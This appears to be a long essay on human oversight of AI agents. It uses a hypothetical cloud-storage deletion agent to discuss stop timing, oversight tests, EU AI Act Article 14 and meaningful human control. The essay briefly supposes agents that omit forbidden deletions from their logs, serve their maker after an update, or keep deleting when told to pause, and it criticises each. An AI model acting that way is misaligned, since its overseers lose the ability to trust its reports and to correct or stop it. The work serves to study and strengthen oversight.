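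The timing mistakes are easy to miss in a list of a supervisor's powers, because she has a stop button in each case. Whether the button protects the files depends on when she uses it.

Barrett and colleagues apply STPA to loss of control over AI. They treat a system as safe while it operates within set limits, called safety constraints, and say that someone has lost control when it leaves them. Staying within the limits doesn't prove that anyone has control, since an unsupervised agent may spare the tax records by luck. Barrett and colleagues look for causes in the controller's decisions and beliefs, the controlled process, and the actuators, sensors and delays between them. They also stress that a system can become hazardous while every component behaves as intended. In the storage example, the auditors could still lack their files even if the agent deleted the right folder, the provider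 carried out the command correctly and finance followed its usual procedure.

The analysis covers a simple type of control system. It leaves out several arrangements that matter for agents, including multiple AI agents and controllers that combine a human with an AI. It also does not cover how to give an AI system the right goals.

A careful STPA analyst might reach the same control specification without Pacherie's division, by writing separate constraints for commands, circumstances and plans. But her division prompts the analyst to look for all three. A diagram with a supervisor, a log and a stop button can look complete even if nobody has considered how the supervisor would learn that the plan had changed.

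### Filling it in for the storage job

The answers depend heavily on how the company arranges the work. In the hypothetical versions below, deletions are permanent, the agent deletes 50 files per second, and a stop takes 8 seconds.

In one arrangement, the agent asks the supervisor to approve every action.

| Approving every action | Motor | Situational | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The supervisor, when she accepts or refuses the exact command | The supervisor, if she knows who is using the files | The supervisor, in the original instruction |
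| Can she predict the next step? | Yes, the command is on her screen | Partly; she knows the action but may not know the circumstances | Poorly; she sees one command at a time |
| What feedback arrives? | The full command beforehand and its result afterwards | Mostly what she looks up herself | The bill, and any record she keeps of past approvals |
| What can she correct? | The command before it runs; after that, she can only stop it | Whether it runs now or later | The instruction, by refusing and explaining why |
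| Correction time against harm | No time limit before approval; afterwards, 8 seconds against 0.02 seconds for the first file | No time limit before approval | No time limit before approval, but she must recognise a bad plan from separate commands |

This gives her the most motor control of the three arrangements, but it takes a lot of her time. If the agent proposes deletions in 2,000 folders and she spends 15 seconds on each, the review takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that such continuous review defeats the purpose of using an agent. Its example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, who would save little time if she had to approve each one.

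The approvals also give her little rational control. Each request to delete an old folder may look sensible, and she may need to see many before she realises the agent is working backwards through the company's tax years. By then she has approved several irreversible deletions.

Alternatively, the supervisor reviews and approves a plan at nine in the morning, and the agent carries it out without asking her for anything else. It posts a progress note every ten minutes.

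| Approving the plan | Motor | Situational | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The agent writes the commands; the supervisor can set permissions in advance | The supervisor in the morning, the agent after that | The supervisor, who can change the goal and the steps |
| Can she predict the next step? | She knows its purpose but not the exact command | Only while circumstances stay as they were at nine | Yes, unless the agent revises the plan |
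| What feedback arrives? | A log, if she has it open | A note every ten minutes | The plan, then notes on finished steps |
| What can she correct? | She can stop a command but not adjust it | She can pause the agent or postpone a later step | She can replace any step that has not begun |
| Correction time against harm | 8 seconds against 0.02 seconds | Up to ten minutes to hear of a problem, plus the stop | No time limit before the start; after a revision, as long as it takes her to hear of it |

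Her rational control is much better here. She can see that the plan is almost all deletions and tell the agent to move files to cheaper storage instead. But if finance starts copying files at two in the afternoon, she could not have considered that when she approved the plan at nine. The agent can delete 30,000 files in the ten minutes between notes, so it might empty the folder before she hears that it has started. The consultant in Feng and colleagues' scheme could pause the agent and request changes, but neither would bring back permanently deleted files.

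In the last arrangement, the supervisor sets the goal and some constraints, leaves the agent to work overnight, and audits the result at nine the next morning.

| Goal with a later audit | Motor | Situational | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The agent, within the permissions | The agent, within the written constraints | The supervisor states the goal; the agent interprets it |
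| Can she predict the next step? | No | No | She can predict the intended result but not the steps |
| What feedback arrives? | The log, the next morning | The log and any complaints from colleagues | The bill, the log and the agent's reasons for its choices |
| What can she correct? | Permissions for the next run | Constraints for the next run | The goal and constraints for the next run |
| Correction time against harm | Up to several hours against 0.02 seconds | Up to several hours against however long the files remain | Up to several hours against the first deletion of a protected record |

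If deletion is permanent, this arrangement leaves her almost no control over the current run beyond the limits she set beforehand. Those limits can still be strong, since credentials that block deletion in the tax folder work even while she is asleep.

The company has more control if the provider keeps deleted files for thirty days. A mistake made at two in the morning is then easy to reverse at nine, if the audit finds it. But if the job runs for a month and the audit takes place on day 35, files that the agent deleted in the first four days can no longer be recovered. The company could therefore regain a good deal of control by holding the audit a week earlier, without watching the agent any more closely.

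Approving every action gives the supervisor the most control over commands, while approving the plan gives her the most control over the overall direction. Ranking the three arrangements from most control to least would therefore be misleading. Situational control is fragile in all three, because neither the command nor the plan includes the crucial fact that finance is using the folder. To improve it, the company needs a source of feedback outside the agent, such as a list of files in use.

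### Testing the answers

A supervisor can fill in these tables honestly and still be wrong. She may believe that stopping the agent takes eight seconds because the manual gives that figure, or that the agent will follow a new constraint because it replied "understood". Each kind of control needs its own test, which she should run on copies of the data.

A supervisor can test motor control by timing how quickly a stop takes effect. She tells the agent to delete a set of numbered dummy files, presses stop, and records how many more files disappear and for how long. She repeats this while the model is producing its next request, while a command is running, and while an earlier command is running in the background. Stopping the model may not stop a command that the provider has already received. The slowest stop matters more than the average, and a short series of trials can miss it. If 30 independent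 stops all take effect within eight seconds, nearly 10% of all stops could still be slower, at the 95% confidence level.

She also has to inspect the state of the system after the stop, since half a database can be worse than a whole one or none. A good result shows that she can end a command, which is the least that motor control involves. For a moment, the people whose hands followed the jumping target when they meant to stop lacked even that ability. To adjust a command, she would need to see and edit it before it runs.

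To test situational control, a colleague plants a deviation by starting a process that reads files in a folder the agent is about to delete. The colleague doesn't tell the supervisor which run will include it. The colleague records when the supervisor could first have seen the problem, when her intervention took effect and when the agent reached the first irreversible step. The supervisor passes only if her intervention took effect before that step. If the agent notices the process and pauses on its own, the job is safer, but that run hasn't tested whether the supervisor would have noticed the problem.

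Some runs should contain no deviation. A supervisor who stops all twenty runs will catch all ten planted problems, but she will also halt ten runs that were going well. The test probably overstates how well she usually performs, because she is likely to watch more closely when she knows a colleague may have planted something.

To test rational control, the supervisor changes a constraint during the run. When the agent is halfway through, she tells it to keep all server logs until the audit ends. The agent should remove deleting logs from its plan, then find the savings elsewhere or report that it can't reach 20%. She has to judge it by its later actions, because a model can acknowledge an instruction and then continue with the old steps.

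This test uses an idea that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* takes from work on meaningful human control. The idea is that a system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. One changed plan is weak evidence, since a language model may produce different plans on different runs anyway. The supervisor could start ten runs from the same point and add the constraint in five of them, chosen at random. Suppose those five keep the logs and the other five delete them. If the constraint made no difference, random assignment would produce that split only once in 252 times. She should also try an irrelevant change, such as renaming the project. If the agent then keeps the logs too, it is reacting to the interruption rather than to her reason.

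When the agent fails, the supervisor needs to find out where oversight broke down. The paper names four places where anticipatory oversight can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. On the storage job, she may have worded the constraint badly (specification), or the agent may have turned "server logs" into a rule that misses compressed copies (translation). The agent may have had the right rule and broken it (compliance), or it may have left the forbidden deletions out of the log, so that she wrongly concluded that it complied (inspection).

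Even a perfect result covers only the constraints she thought to add. Rational control also includes noticing a conflict that nobody pointed out. To test this, a colleague could give her a plan that meets the 20% target by deleting records from a protected tax year, and see whether she approves it. She should repeat all these tests after any change to the model, the runtime or the permissions, since each can alter the answers.

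### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

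Much of this matches the control specification. Understanding the system helps the supervisor predict it, monitoring requires feedback, and overriding or stopping the system is a form of correction. The "safe state" adds a useful condition to the timed stop. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database might not meet it. The law also covers the tendency to trust a system too much. The control specification leaves this out because it describes the supervisor's options rather than her state of mind.

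Article 14 is less specific about time and plans. It sets no maximum delay for a stop and does not require providers to compare the delay with how quickly harm could occur. The ability to reverse an output is of little use once the agent has permanently deleted a file. The article also does not expressly require that a supervisor be able to review a plan, learn of revisions to it or change a constraint during a run. It does require oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could argue that an agent that plans for days needs oversight of its plans. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes setting an agenda beforehand and refining it after inspection as arguably in line with the article. That reading is plausible, but a provider could also read the list of abilities as requiring little more than a good monitoring screen and a stop button.

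The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to including rational control. Its definition of loss of control, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, involves people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Directing a model is more than being able to halt it. But the code covers models in general and does not specify what the supervisor of a particular job should be able to see or change.

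Whether Article 14 covers an agent depends on what people use it for. High-risk systems include those for certain uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams. They also include safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that tidies a company's cloud storage would normally fall outside these categories, however much autonomy it has. The same agent would probably fall within them if the company used it to rank job applicants.

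These duties do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed some of the Act's deadlines. The deadline for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, by the leasing industry's federation.

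## Is it enough that the agent answers to human reasons?

Article 14 describes oversight as watching, overriding and stopping a system while it runs. Some philosophers of technology think a person can control a system without doing any of this, provided that it responds to the right human reasons and that someone who understands it accepts responsibility for what it does. If they are right, the supervisor who leaves the storage agent to work overnight may be in control of it while she sleeps.

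The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, object that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant. A person "in the loop" may lack meaningful control, because she may only press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Even if her choices make a real difference to the outcome, she lacks such control if she misjudges what the system can do.

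### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The theory holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may recognise that he ought to help someone in the street but be unable to leave the house, so his decision does not respond to that reason. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but through a process that someone else put there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements to actions that people carry out through machines, and call the extended requirements tracking and tracing.

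A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. As in the test with a changed constraint, the system must be one that would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies in its photographs only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A storage agent could have the same defect. Suppose it spares every tax record only because it deletes folders with "log" in their names, and no tax records are in such a folder. If somebody put tax records in a folder called "VAT log", the agent would delete them.

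An agent can meet the tracking condition without responding perfectly to human reasons. How responsive it must be depends on the setting, so a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. People can also improve tracking by changing the agent's surroundings. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still meet the condition if the city gives the car a separate lane, and the storage company could move its tax records to an account the agent can't reach.

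### Tracing and the responsibility gap

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that other people may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases in which responsibility traces back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving.

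Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want this condition to close what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a system causes harm but nobody had the knowledge and control needed to be responsible for it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses such a case. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects an applicant called April on the recommendation of an accredited computer program. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to believe it isn't, and it gives no reasons for its recommendations. Herbert doesn't seem to be to blame for the discrimination. He also can't explain it, and it doesn't express his values.

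A gap can also open when the people involved collectively know everything they need to know. Suppose the firm that sells the storage agent knows that it sometimes misreads record-keeping rules, but assumes that customers will check its work. The head of IT accepts that she is responsible for the records, but believes that the firm has built the rules into the agent. The tracing condition fails because no single person both understands the agent and accepts responsibility.

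An explanation from the agent might not help. A supervisor who doesn't know tax law could receive an accurate explanation of each deletion and still not know which ones were illegal. Kozlovski quotes Santoni de Sio's later view that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control an event from a distance and well before it happens, and neither condition includes a stop button. They discuss Roorda's proposal that a commander can control a weapon that chooses its own targets if he follows a proper procedure before launching it. They accept that this is possible in principle, but doubt that existing procedures ensure that commanders understand such weapons well enough.

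### The proximity scale

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, but a single action usually has many. A car turns right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange such reasons on a proximity scale, according to how closely they influence the system's behaviour. Near reasons, like the intention to brake, are usually simple and come shortly before the behaviour. Distant reasons are more complex and affect the behaviour only through nearer ones. Laws and social norms are at the far end, so the scale includes the reasons of companies and states as well as the user's.

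On the storage job, part of the scale might look like this:

| Reason, nearest first | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|
| Delete the folder of 2022 invoices now | The supervisor |
| Cut the storage bill by 20% this month | The supervisor, on the company's behalf |
| Keep the company's costs down | The management |
| Preserve tax records for the required number of years | The state, through its laws |

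Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use a simple rule to illustrate how an engineer might apply the scale, and Tiebosch restates it in two steps. First, the system should respond to a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. Second, among the reasons that pass this test, the system should respond to the nearest.

Suppose the supervisor is behind on her target and orders the agent to delete the 2022 invoices, which the law requires the company to keep. The order conflicts with the law and with her original instruction to keep every such record, so the agent should not carry it out. The nearest reason it can still act on is the 20% target, which it can try to meet in other ways, such as moving the invoices to cheaper storage. On this account, the agent keeps the job under human control by disobeying the person in charge of it. This is less odd if she gave the order by mistake,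 because she also wanted to keep the records.

But the rule gives bad results if only the order changes. Suppose it is the last evening of the month, and the supervisor tells the agent to pause because finance is copying files. Pausing would make the agent miss the savings target, which is a more distant reason than her order, so an agent that followed the rule literally would keep deleting.

Distance is a poor measure of importance. The rule works in the first case because the law on tax records is both distant and important, but a trivial aim can also be distant, and an urgent warning can be near. The rule also relies on the system to judge whether two reasons conflict. If the agent wrongly classifies some invoices as still protected by law, it will refuse a lawful order. That mistake does little harm, since the files are still there the next day, but a mistaken refusal to stop could be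 permanent. A company that used the rule would need to exempt orders to stop, preferably by building the stop into the runtime. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an illustration, so these cases are reasons not to use it unchanged, rather than objections to the scale.

### Do near and distant reasons match situational and rational control?

The scale and Pacherie's model both draw on Michael Bratman's work on intentions, from which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take the distinction between near and distant. They connect this distinction with a model by the traffic psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvres and operational control of the vehicle. One might conclude that an agent gives the supervisor situational control if it responds to her near reasons, and rational control if it responds to her distant ones.

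Having the agent answer to human reasons often works. An order to wait until finance has finished is a near reason, and following it adjusts the action to its circumstances. The duty to keep tax records is a distant reason, and checking the plan against it is part of rational control.

The scale doesn't match situational control when timing matters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine someone on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, with a delay of about 14 minutes. They point out that the delay doesn't affect the scale, because only the order of the reasons counts and the intention to steer is still the nearest. But if the vehicle will reach the crater in ten minutes, the driver lacks situational control, because the command will arrive about four minutes too late, however faithfully the vehicle responds to it.

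A near reason can also be badly informed, because it depends on how a person sees the circumstances. Situational control means checking an action against the circumstances themselves. When the supervisor orders a deletion without knowing that finance is using the folder, an agent that obeys responds to her near reason, but neither of them has checked the situation.

Pacherie's rational control concerns a person's own goals and commitments, whereas the distant reasons on the scale include laws that the supervisor may never have heard of. An agent could follow an obscure rule on customs documents without her being able to tell. It would then be responding to a distant reason, but she would have no rational control over that part of the job. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio raise a similar worry about Michon's model. Under that model, a person could count as being in control because a system follows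 her general plan, even if she doesn't understand the processes that carry it out.

### Does more autonomy mean less control?

Critics of meaningful human control argue that a person can't give a system more autonomy without giving up some control, since the purpose of autonomy is to relieve her of decisions. Research on organisations seems to support them. Mateescu notes in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that theories of delegation repeatedly describe a trade-off in which the person who delegates gains the other party's expertise but loses some direct control over the work.

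Tiebosch replies that the conflict disappears if control is defined as responsiveness to reasons and clear responsibility, and adds that experiments on felt agency support the tracking condition. This redefinition doesn't answer the critics by itself, because they can say that the kind of control they care about is still lost.

Wood (2026) offers a better reply. Wood defends autonomous weapons that nobody can redirect after launch, arguing that people can control them by limiting them in advance. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields. They can also limit its range, set it to switch itself off after an hour, or require several sensors to agree before it fires. Each limit rules out some possible outcomes,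 even though nobody watches the weapon afterwards.

The supervisor can do the same with the storage agent. She can give it access only to the server logs, have its permissions expire at six in the morning, and run it on a Sunday, when finance is unlikely to be working. Within those limits the agent can choose every step itself, and its autonomy doesn't reduce her control over the tax records. So autonomy and control don't always trade off, but they do when something happens that she did not foresee. If the auditors come in that Sunday, she can't adapt the decisions she has left to the agent to account for their visit.

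Wood's argument also depends on assumptions that fit weapons better than AI agents. The argument excludes systems that keep learning after deployment. Even if a language-model agent does not retrain itself during a task, it revises its plan in response to what it finds. Its user can therefore foresee less of what it will do and has to rely more on limits built into the runtime.

### Whose reasons count?

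Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but deliberately leave open which humans. A system can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator, if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of others, such as its designers or the legislature. It can be under such control even when it serves a bad purpose, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon in an unlawful attack. Suryana states in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026) that designers need mechanisms to identify the relevant people.

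This matters to a supervisor because the agent can be under human control without being under hers. Suppose company policy is to delete customers' emails after a year, and she tells the agent to keep one batch because a customer has complained. The illustrative rule favours the policy because it is more distant than her order. If the agent deletes the emails, it is still answering to human reasons, but they are the management's rather than hers.

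In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the debate has confused two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who wants to stay dry and wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because theories of responsibility concern the ability to act on good reasons, and even a person under hypnosis acts on motivating ones.

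On the storage job, the supervisor may want to delete the invoices because she believes the required period has ended. If it hasn't, an agent that tracks normative reasons would keep them, which seems right. Kozlovski describes a case where tracking normative reasons seems wrong. A gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong reasons not to go, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse.

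Veluwenkamp also finds a conflict between using normative reasons and claiming that tracking shows who is in control. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a moral reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If preserving the invoices would prevent harm, the supervisor, the programmer and the tax inspector all have the same reason to preserve them, so an agent that responds to that reason does not respond to one of them more than to the others. Defenders of the framework could reject those moral theories, but many people hold them. Defenders could instead return to motivating reasons, but they would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible. This is probably the best of the three options, but it means that an agent's good conduct is no evidence that any particular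 person controls it.

Sometimes reasons don't settle a choice even when everyone agrees on them. Kozlovski borrows an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it would be strange to call them exactly equal. The storage agent may face a smaller version of this choice if it could reach its target either by deleting old marketing films or by reducing the quality of archived photographs, and the company's reasons favour neither. Tracking those reasons then doesn't determine which option to pick, so the agent makes the choice itself. A supervisor who wants to make such choices needs the agent to recognise them and ask.

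### Can a system follow a person's reasons without being under her control?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that train passengers carry out their plans without being able to influence the route or the speed. A passenger to Edinburgh gets what she wants but doesn't control the train. The tracking condition can explain why, since the train would still go to Edinburgh if she changed her mind halfway.

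A harder case is an agent that would respond to every change in its supervisor's reasons, but only because its maker designed it to. Suppose the supervisor can neither stop the storage agent nor change its settings. The agent reads the company's messages, works out what she has reason to want, and does it. Then the maker installs an update, and the agent begins to favour storage plans that earn the maker more money. The agent tracked her reasons until the update, but she had no say in whether it would continue to.

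Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that tracking is only one of their two conditions. The other is tracing, and they say that a system is not under human control unless someone understands it and accepts responsibility for it, however well it responds to reasons. But an engineer at the company that made the agent might meet this condition. The agent would then be under meaningful human control both before and after the update, even though the supervisor could not have corrected it at either time.

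She therefore needs something that tracking and tracing don't guarantee. Mateescu's conditions for legitimate delegation come closer to providing it. The user must authorise the agent's activities and be able to revoke that authority, and the agent's scope must be limited. The user must also be able to reconstruct what the agent did and why, and to interrupt, revise or refuse its actions. Mateescu argues that she needs the power to interrupt even a well-behaved agent, because it may act consistently on the objectives it received and still produce a result that she rejects once she considers the wider circumstances. The last condition is that delegation should not weaken the user's own ability to supervise and judge.

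A supervisor who understands an agent and decides to start it on a short, predictable job controls the job through that decision, much as someone who posts a letter controls where it goes. A defender of control at a distance might object that requiring more than this asks for too much. That objection becomes weaker the longer the job lasts and the more the agent changes its own plan, because the supervisor's decision to start it then determines less of what happens.

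### Is the demand too vague to be useful?

Wood objects that the best-known calls for meaningful human control often don't specify what it would look like in practice, and that some versions are "bans in disguise". For example, requiring a person to control each individual attack would ban some anti-missile defences that armed forces already have, because these must react without waiting for a person.

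Wood also argues that the tracking condition is too strict. If someone sets her office thermostat and then forgets to turn it up for a meeting with a colleague whose illness makes him sensitive to cold, the thermostat can't respond to her moral reason for making the room warmer. But she still controls the temperature.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer the thermostat example because they apply the tracking condition to the whole system, including the people who operate it. The thermostat and its owner together can respond to the colleague's illness if the owner remembers it. But then "the system tracks human reasons" may mean only that an attentive person responds to them. The condition would then give little guidance on how the machine should behave when nobody is attending to it, which is when the supervisor of an overnight job most needs that guidance.

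On vagueness, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the relevant people, the relevant reasons and the required responsiveness all depend on context. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees, and Suryana describes meaningful human control as a principle to guide design rather than an end-state. These replies are reasonable for a general theory, but a company can't use them to tell whether its storage agent meets the criteria unless someone also writes down whose reasons the agent must follow on this job, and how reliably.

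Wood's own criterion is whether a system extends a person's will or takes over from it. A weapon that its user understands and has carefully limited can extend her will even when she can't call it back. A program that recommends targets may take over from the people who approve its recommendations if they have stopped judging them. On this view, a supervisor who approves the storage agent's proposals because it seems better informed than she is may have less control than one who set strict limits and left it unattended. The criterion is useful because it recognizes that more human involvement doesn't always mean more control. But it is hard to apply, because the same approval request can extend a supervisor's will or take over from it, depending on how she treats the request.

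### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was nearest to it. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator who had little power to prevent a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

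A responsibility gap leaves nobody responsible, while in a moral crumple zone someone is blamed without having had enough control to justify it. The two can occur together, because an organisation may respond to a responsibility gap by blaming the person who was closest to the controls.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss a fatal 2016 crash that shows how this can happen, although they do not use Elish's term. A Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. The system required drivers to stay alert and be ready to take over, and the company argued that he had ignored repeated warnings. The car would have responded if he had braked. But he may not have had the training to supervise such a car or known how poorly he would do it, and the name "autopilot" may have misled him. The car was also not designed to react when he stopped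 responding. It could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane, which would have served his more distant aim of arriving alive.

Two years later, a self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a safety driver on board. Kozlovski argues that arbitrarily declaring the safety driver responsible does not satisfy the tracing condition. The driver needs suitable training, and the system has to make it possible for her to act on her responsibility.

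Approval requests could put the storage supervisor in the same position. If she approves 2,000 deletions in a day and one of them destroys a tax record, the log will show her name beside it, but not that she had 15 seconds to decide and couldn't see what the folder contained. In its announcement of a discussion of AI agents, the research institute Data & Society (2026) says that approval prompts and pause buttons work only when users can recognise a mistake and intervene before its consequences spread.

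An employer may still have good reasons to make someone answerable for the job. Some legal liability requires only a causal connection to the harm, so the company could agree to pay for lost records without claiming that anyone was at fault. Blaming the supervisor personally, however, implies that she could have known better and acted otherwise.

Van den Hoven has argued that before relying on an automated system, a pilot should check whether it will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a crash even if he could no longer prevent it when it came. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. The head of IT could likewise try out the approval screen on copies of the data before she accepts the job of approving deletions. If the screen doesn't show her what a folder contains, she can ask for a better one or turn down the job. If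 the company gives her neither option, it has little ground for blaming her when a tax record disappears.

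## Does feeling in control show that one is in control?

People can feel that they caused things they had no part in, so the head of IT may be misled if she accepts the job because she felt in control when she tried out the approval screen. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which participants typed letters at random for five minutes without seeing the screen. They had earlier come across the word "deer" in a seemingly unrelated task. The experimenter pretended that a program had found words in their typing, and asked how strongly they felt they had authored each one. Nobody had typed any of the words, but participants rated "deer" higher than the rest.

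In another experiment, by Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, the participant faced a mirror with her arms at her sides while someone hidden behind her reached forward through the sleeves of her smock. If she heard instructions describing each movement just before it happened, she reported some control over the arms. Instructions that came after the movement had no such effect. Wegner proposes that people infer they caused an event if they thought of it just beforehand, the thought fits the event, and they see no other likely cause. On the storage job, the supervisor thinks about a lower bill and then sees one. She also knows that an agent is doing the work, which should weaken the illusion but may not remove it.

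Feeling in control can change what people do. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) note in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* that gamblers place higher bets when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. A supervisor who feels in control might likewise give an agent wider permissions than she should.

### Ratings and intentional binding

Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, for example on a scale from 1 to 9. Such ratings are direct, but people give them after they know how things turned out. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, point out that participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt the same in all of them. In many experiments that delay the effect of a key press, ratings fall steadily as the delay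 grows, although participants still perceive that the key caused the effect.

The main alternative is intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary act and its effect as closer in time than they are. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras reported it in 2002. In the original method, participants watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. In some trials they only press the key, and in others they only hear the tone, which shows how accurately they time each event on its own. In the remaining trials, the key press produces the tone 250 milliseconds later, and participants tend to place the press too late and the tone too early. If the press seemed 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, the interval would seem to last 250 − 15 − 45 = 190 milliseconds.

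A quicker method is to ask people how long the interval lasted. This can't show which event's perceived time shifted, but it suits tasks that leave people no time to watch a clock.

Binding is an attractive measure because participants judge only time, so they have less opportunity to give the answer they think they should. It also disappears when the movement is involuntary, and the interval may even seem longer than it was. But the estimates are noisy, so researchers have to average many trials and can't use binding to tell whether a supervisor felt in control of one particular deletion. The experiments in this section that measure binding also use intervals of at most a second and a half, while a storage agent may delete a folder hours after its supervisor's instruction.

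Binding also appears for acts that someone else performs, which raises a more basic doubt about what it measures. Didion and colleagues summarise two such experiments. In one, by Obhi and Hall, one person pressed a button, a partner followed, and a tone sounded. Only the person who had gone first claimed to have caused the tone, but both showed binding. In the other, by Pfister and colleagues, a leader pressed a key to signal a follower to press a second key, and the leader showed binding for the follower's press.

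Obhi and Hall suggest that the partners had formed a joint "we" identity and felt agency together. Binding could also be a general effect of seeing one event cause another, whoever is acting. If so, a supervisor might show binding just from watching a command delete a folder. However, Obhi and Hall did not find the same binding when they replaced the human partner with a computer, which is hard to explain if binding depends only on seeing a causal link. Studies also conflict on whether binding and ratings are correlated, so a result on one measure may not hold for the other.

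### Automation that makes people feel less in control

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, measured both in a simulated flight task. As Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) describe it in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, participants watched a flight plan until another plane came into conflict with it, then chose and carried out a command to resolve the conflict. They learned from a sound and a visual message whether the command had worked, and estimated the time between the key press and the sound.

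The task was to choose a heading, enter it, and execute it with a key press. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three steps. At the next level, the computer chose the heading, and at the one after that it also entered it, so the participant only pressed the key. At the highest level, the computer did everything. Participants' sense of agency fell as automation rose, both in their ratings and in their binding. Since the two measures have different weaknesses, their agreement makes the result more convincing than either would be alone.

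The order in which the computer took over the steps of the flight task limits how far the result applies to agents. The computer took over the decision first and the key press last, so participants on the middle levels carried out decisions they hadn't made. The supervisor of the storage agent has roughly the opposite job, since she decides on the goal and the agent issues the commands. No level of the flight task left only the decision to the person, so the experiment can't show how much in control she would feel.

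In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) varied how much a computer helped people with a task. Participants kept their sense of agency when the computer helped a little but lost some of it when the computer helped a lot, even though the help still brought them closer to their goals.

Berberian and Le Blaye's review also reports a small preliminary experiment on a semi-automated robot, and its results suggest that people judge their control by both their own influence and the result. The robot moved across a screen towards a target and avoided obstacles by itself, and participants could change its speed and direction. The experimenters gave them 30%, 50% or 70% of the authority over its movement. How much control participants felt depended on their share of authority and on how well the task went, but not on whether the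 robot took 400 milliseconds or a full second to respond to their commands. The longer delay leaves a person with less control over a robot heading for an obstacle, so participants' feeling of control did not reflect a real difference in how much they had.

### Assistance that makes people feel more in control

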